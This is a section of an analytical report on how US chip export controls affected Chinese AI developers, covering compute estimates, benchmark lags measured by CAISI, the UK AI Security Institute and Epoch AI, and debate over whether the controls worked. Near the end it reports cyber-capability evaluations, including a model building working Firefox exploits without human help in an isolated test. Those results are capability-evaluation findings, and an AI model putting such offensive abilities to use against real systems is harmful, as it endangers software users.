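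## What the shortage cost Chinese developers

The cost of the shortage depends first on how much compute Chinese developers have, and outsiders can only estimate that within wide limits.

### The compute gap

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese companies had access to as much compute as 2.8 million H100s in early 2026, with a 90% range from 1.8 million to 4.8 million. The total has four parts:

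| Source | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips rented through the cloud | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |

The figures for legal purchases are the most certain because the sellers report to investors. ChinaTalk estimated most of the smuggled chips and all of the rented ones with simulations that drew random values for each uncertain input 200,000 times. A single news item can shift the results. The Super Micro case alone raised the estimate for 2025 smuggling from 240,000 to 312,000. A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on the compute China needs to train and run its models, came to nearly the same total.

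Brookings considers the reported use of foreign data centers to evade the controls "marginal." By ChinaTalk's median estimates, rented and smuggled chips make up just over half of Chinese compute, and the November 2026 rule threatens the larger source.

Epoch AI, which counts chip deliveries, found that 72% of the world's new AI compute since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The estimate relies mainly on customs records, because companies in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). China's share is higher by number of chips, at 18%, because its chips are slower. In the first half of 2026, the American share of new compute rose to 78%.

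The two estimates are reasonably consistent. ChinaTalk's total is 14% of the 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counts worldwide, or 9% without the rented chips, which customs records assign to countries such as Malaysia.

The Substrate forecast that China would acquire the equivalent of 320,000 B300s in 2026, or about 730,000 H100s in 8-bit arithmetic, with a 90% range of 150,000 to 600,000 B300s. The forecast excluded rented chips and expected 60% of the total, or roughly 440,000 chips, to come from legal H200 imports. Nvidia's reported sales suggest only about 80,000 by late October, and Beijing kept most H200s out of the mainland. The forecast also expected Huawei to add only about 180,000 H100-equivalents, while Epoch AI's newer estimate is 880,000. Since the forecast was too high for H200s and too low for Huawei, the total may still fall within its range.

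IFP, a Washington think tank, calculated that with no chip exports to China and no smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026. If Nvidia could sell China the B30A, a scaled-down Blackwell chip, the ratio would fall below 4. The US government did not allow B30A sales, but smuggling continued, so the real ratio is probably between the two.

The gap is also visible when comparing individual data centers. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's large site in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents and will have 141,000 in early 2028. OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, is designed for more than 300,000 B300s' worth of compute, over eight times what Horinger has now.

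### What an "equivalent" leaves out

ChinaTalk calculates H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's. This leaves out memory, software and the links between chips, so it can understate or overstate a chip's usefulness, depending on the task.

The 1.5 million H20s that China bought equal only 224,000 H100s in raw speed, but an H20 generates text faster than an H100 when it serves few users. Epoch AI has built a separate index for inference because chips can differ much more in inference performance than in raw speed.

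The measure overstates Chinese chips' performance in training. Meituan used about 17% of its chips' peak speed to train LongCat-2.0, by the best available estimate, while DeepSeek used 35% to train V3. If all Chinese-made chips did as poorly as Meituan's, the 904,000 equivalents in the table would do the training work of about 440,000 H100s.

A national total also includes chips that are scattered across many companies and sites and cannot share one large training run. Jensen Huang has argued that China can make up for weaker chips by using four or ten times as many. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* objects that a single aggregate figure is an incomplete measure.

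ChinaTalk gives too little weight to the rented chips. Because of latency, the delay in sending data over long distances, it doubts that Chinese companies can use them for large training runs. But a run whose chips are all in Malaysia does not depend on sending data to and from Beijing, and Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest models this way.

### What developers went without

DeepSeek has been unusually open about the shortage. In its December 2025 report on V3.2, it wrote that the model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because it was trained with less compute. DeepSeek planned to fix this with more pre-training.

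The V4 models suggest that DeepSeek was right to link factual knowledge to training compute. On the factual test SimpleQA Verified, V4-Flash scored only slightly higher than V3.2, while V4-Pro, which used about four times as much pre-training compute as V4-Flash, scored almost twice as high. V4-Pro also has far more parameters in which to store facts, so compute may not explain the whole gain, but training a model of that size also takes compute.

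The shortage also affected users, because V4-Pro's capacity was limited and a price cut had to wait for Huawei's new systems. R2 missed its launch in 2025 because of the switch to different chips, not a shortage of them.

At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Lin Junyang, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen team, said that OpenAI devoted enormous amounts of compute to research on its next models, while Alibaba needed most of its own just to meet customer demand. Lin said the chance that a Chinese company would overtake the leading American ones within three to five years was at most 20%. Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder, said at the same event that the gap might be widening.

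Cutting research may do more damage than shrinking the final training run. Suppose better methods normally reduce the compute needed for a given result by a factor of four each year. A developer that has only half the compute for its final run then suffers a one-time loss of about six months of progress. If too few experiments instead slow that yearly improvement to a factor of three, the developer falls behind by a factor of 1.33 after one year and 1.78 after two. After about two and a half years, the gap exceeds the factor of two lost by halving the final run, and it keeps growing.

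The slowdown in this example is an assumption, and Chinese developers can soften it by adopting methods that others have published.

### How far behind the models are

The most careful comparisons come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department. CAISI gives models many tests and uses a statistical method called item response theory to estimate the difficulty of the tasks and the ability of the models together. A model 400 points ahead of another on CAISI's scale has ten times the odds of solving a task, the difference between a 50% and a 91% success rate. CAISI measures a Chinese model's lag as the time since an American model first reached the same ability.

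| Evaluator | Chinese model | Area | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek-V4-Pro (April 2026) | Overall | about 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Overall | about 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Cybersecurity | about 4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight model in October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

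The figure for V4-Pro comes from CAISI (2026), and those for GLM-5.2 come from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The assessment rates Zhipu's model as comparable to GPT-5.2 overall. The British results come from Clark's *Import AI 465* (2026), and Epoch AI's come from Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Open-weight models are those whose parameters anyone can download, and the best ones are Chinese.

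The lag has not changed much since 2024. When V3 came out that December, it was close to GPT-4o, which was then 7 months old. Epoch AI's index put the average Chinese lag since 2023 at 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14. In cybersecurity, however, the lag had shrunk by mid-2026 from the 6 to 10 months that the British institute measured through most of 2025.

Headlines disagree about China's lag because it grows every day until the next Chinese release and then drops. In September 2026, *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Associated Press, 2026) described China as closing the gap. By late November, after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned in its headline of a lag of up to nine months. The difference in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays steady, because the best models have improved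 faster since late 2024, according to Epoch AI.

Percentages are even less reliable. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives a gap of about 3%, the lowest on record. CAISI's scores show how much such a figure depends on the test:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (math) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
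| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |

All four models score near the maximum in math, so that test can't distinguish them. GLM-5.2 is far behind on PortBench, CAISI's own test, which developers cannot have trained on because it isn't public.

Kimi K3, released in July, did better than GLM-5.2 but well below the American leaders in a joint test by UK AISI / CAISI (2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. It did not gain full control of the target in any of 41 browser-hacking tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average.

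These lags probably understate the gap between Chinese and US laboratories. CAISI's figure for V4-Pro compares publicly released models, but Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to selected organizations since April. Chinese companies may hold back models too, though they release most of their best ones as open weights.

### How much of the lag comes from compute

A rough calculation shows what lag to expect from the compute gap alone. McGuire writes that the compute in leading training runs has grown by a factor of 4.2 per year. If better methods add another factor of four, as Amodei estimates, the effective compute behind the best models grows about 16.8-fold each year. The United States has received about 7.2 times as much compute as China since 2022. If Chinese developers use equally good methods, the lag should be:

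log 7.2 ÷ log 16.8 ≈ 0.7 years

That is a little over eight months, or ten if methods improve by a factor of only 2.5 per year. The measured lags are similar or somewhat shorter, so compute could plausibly explain most of the gap. But the agreement could be a coincidence, because national totals include chips that serve users rather than train models, and other advantages and disadvantages may cancel out.

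The effect of the chip shortage is hardest to separate from the effect of having less money. According to McGuire, American cloud companies invest seven times as much in data centers as Chinese ones, almost exactly the ratio of American to Chinese compute. McGuire says Chinese companies invest less because they cannot buy enough chips, but smaller budgets alone could produce the same ratio. Zhipu offers a partial test, because its market value rose from $7 billion at its listing in January 2026 to $65 billion in July, according to CAISI. If well-funded Chinese developers stay just as far behind, lack of money becomes a weaker explanation for the gap.

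A lack of talent is an unlikely cause. Chan notes that as many as half of the researchers represented at the 2022 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, were Chinese.

Learning from American models makes Chinese developers' lag look smaller than it otherwise would. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and that American firms help supply training data. Even if such distillation explains only part of the progress, it limits how far developers can catch up. A developer that learns from a rival's answers has to wait for the rival's model, so it would stay some months behind even with unlimited chips.

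### Whether the controls worked

The case that the controls preserved an American lead is strongest on compute. McGuire calculates that exporting 3 million H200s to China in 2026 would have given it more computing power than it could produce domestically in any year before 2028 or 2029. If four companies split the chips equally, each would get 750,000, almost three times the capacity of xAI's Colossus, the largest data center when McGuire wrote. Even Brookings, which opposes wider controls, attributes the lag of Chinese models to the export controls.

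However, a lag does not prove that the controls caused it. American companies were already ahead in October 2022, and nobody can observe how fast Chinese developers would have caught up if they had had unlimited H100s. The controls have clearly limited the chips available to Chinese developers, but their effect on the models is inferred from calculations like the one above.

Critics argue that the controls created the competitor they were meant to hold back. Chan cites figures from the research firm IDC showing that Chinese chips had 41% of the domestic market in 2025, while Nvidia had more than 90% before 2023. China had planned since 2014 to lead the chip industry, but Chan says self-sufficiency became a priority because of US restrictions, starting with those on Huawei under the first Trump administration. Brookings points to Huawei's 2023 phone with a 7-nanometer Chinese processor as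 an early result.

Beijing contributed to that market share by discouraging purchases of the H20. In 2025, McGuire saw this as a negotiating tactic to get better chips. But Beijing restricted the H200 a year later, which makes it more likely that it is pursuing a lasting industrial policy.

Huawei's chips also trail Nvidia's, despite its large share of the home market. Huawei hopes to catch up by stacking layers of logic, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Epoch AI expects the first Ascend chip with stacked logic in 2030, two years after Nvidia's, and does not think China will close the gap this decade even if Huawei meets its targets.

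Both effects can be real, because they occur at different times. Chan thinks the controls slowed Chinese AI in the near term and may speed up Chinese chipmaking in the longer term. The dispute is largely about when AI will matter most. The analyst Timothy B. Lee, quoted by Brookings, wrote that the AI Diffusion Rule seemed designed for a world where transformative AI arrives "within 3–5 years." If it arrives that soon, a lead through 2030 may be worth facing a stronger competitor afterward. If the benefits come mainly from spreading good, cheap models through the economy, as Brookings believes, a lag of several months does China little harm.

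A lead of several months gives security defenders only that long to prepare. In the fall of 2026, Epoch AI had Zhipu's GLM-5.3 attack recent versions of the Firefox browser in an isolated test. The model built working attacks on six versions without human help, for about $1,000 each.
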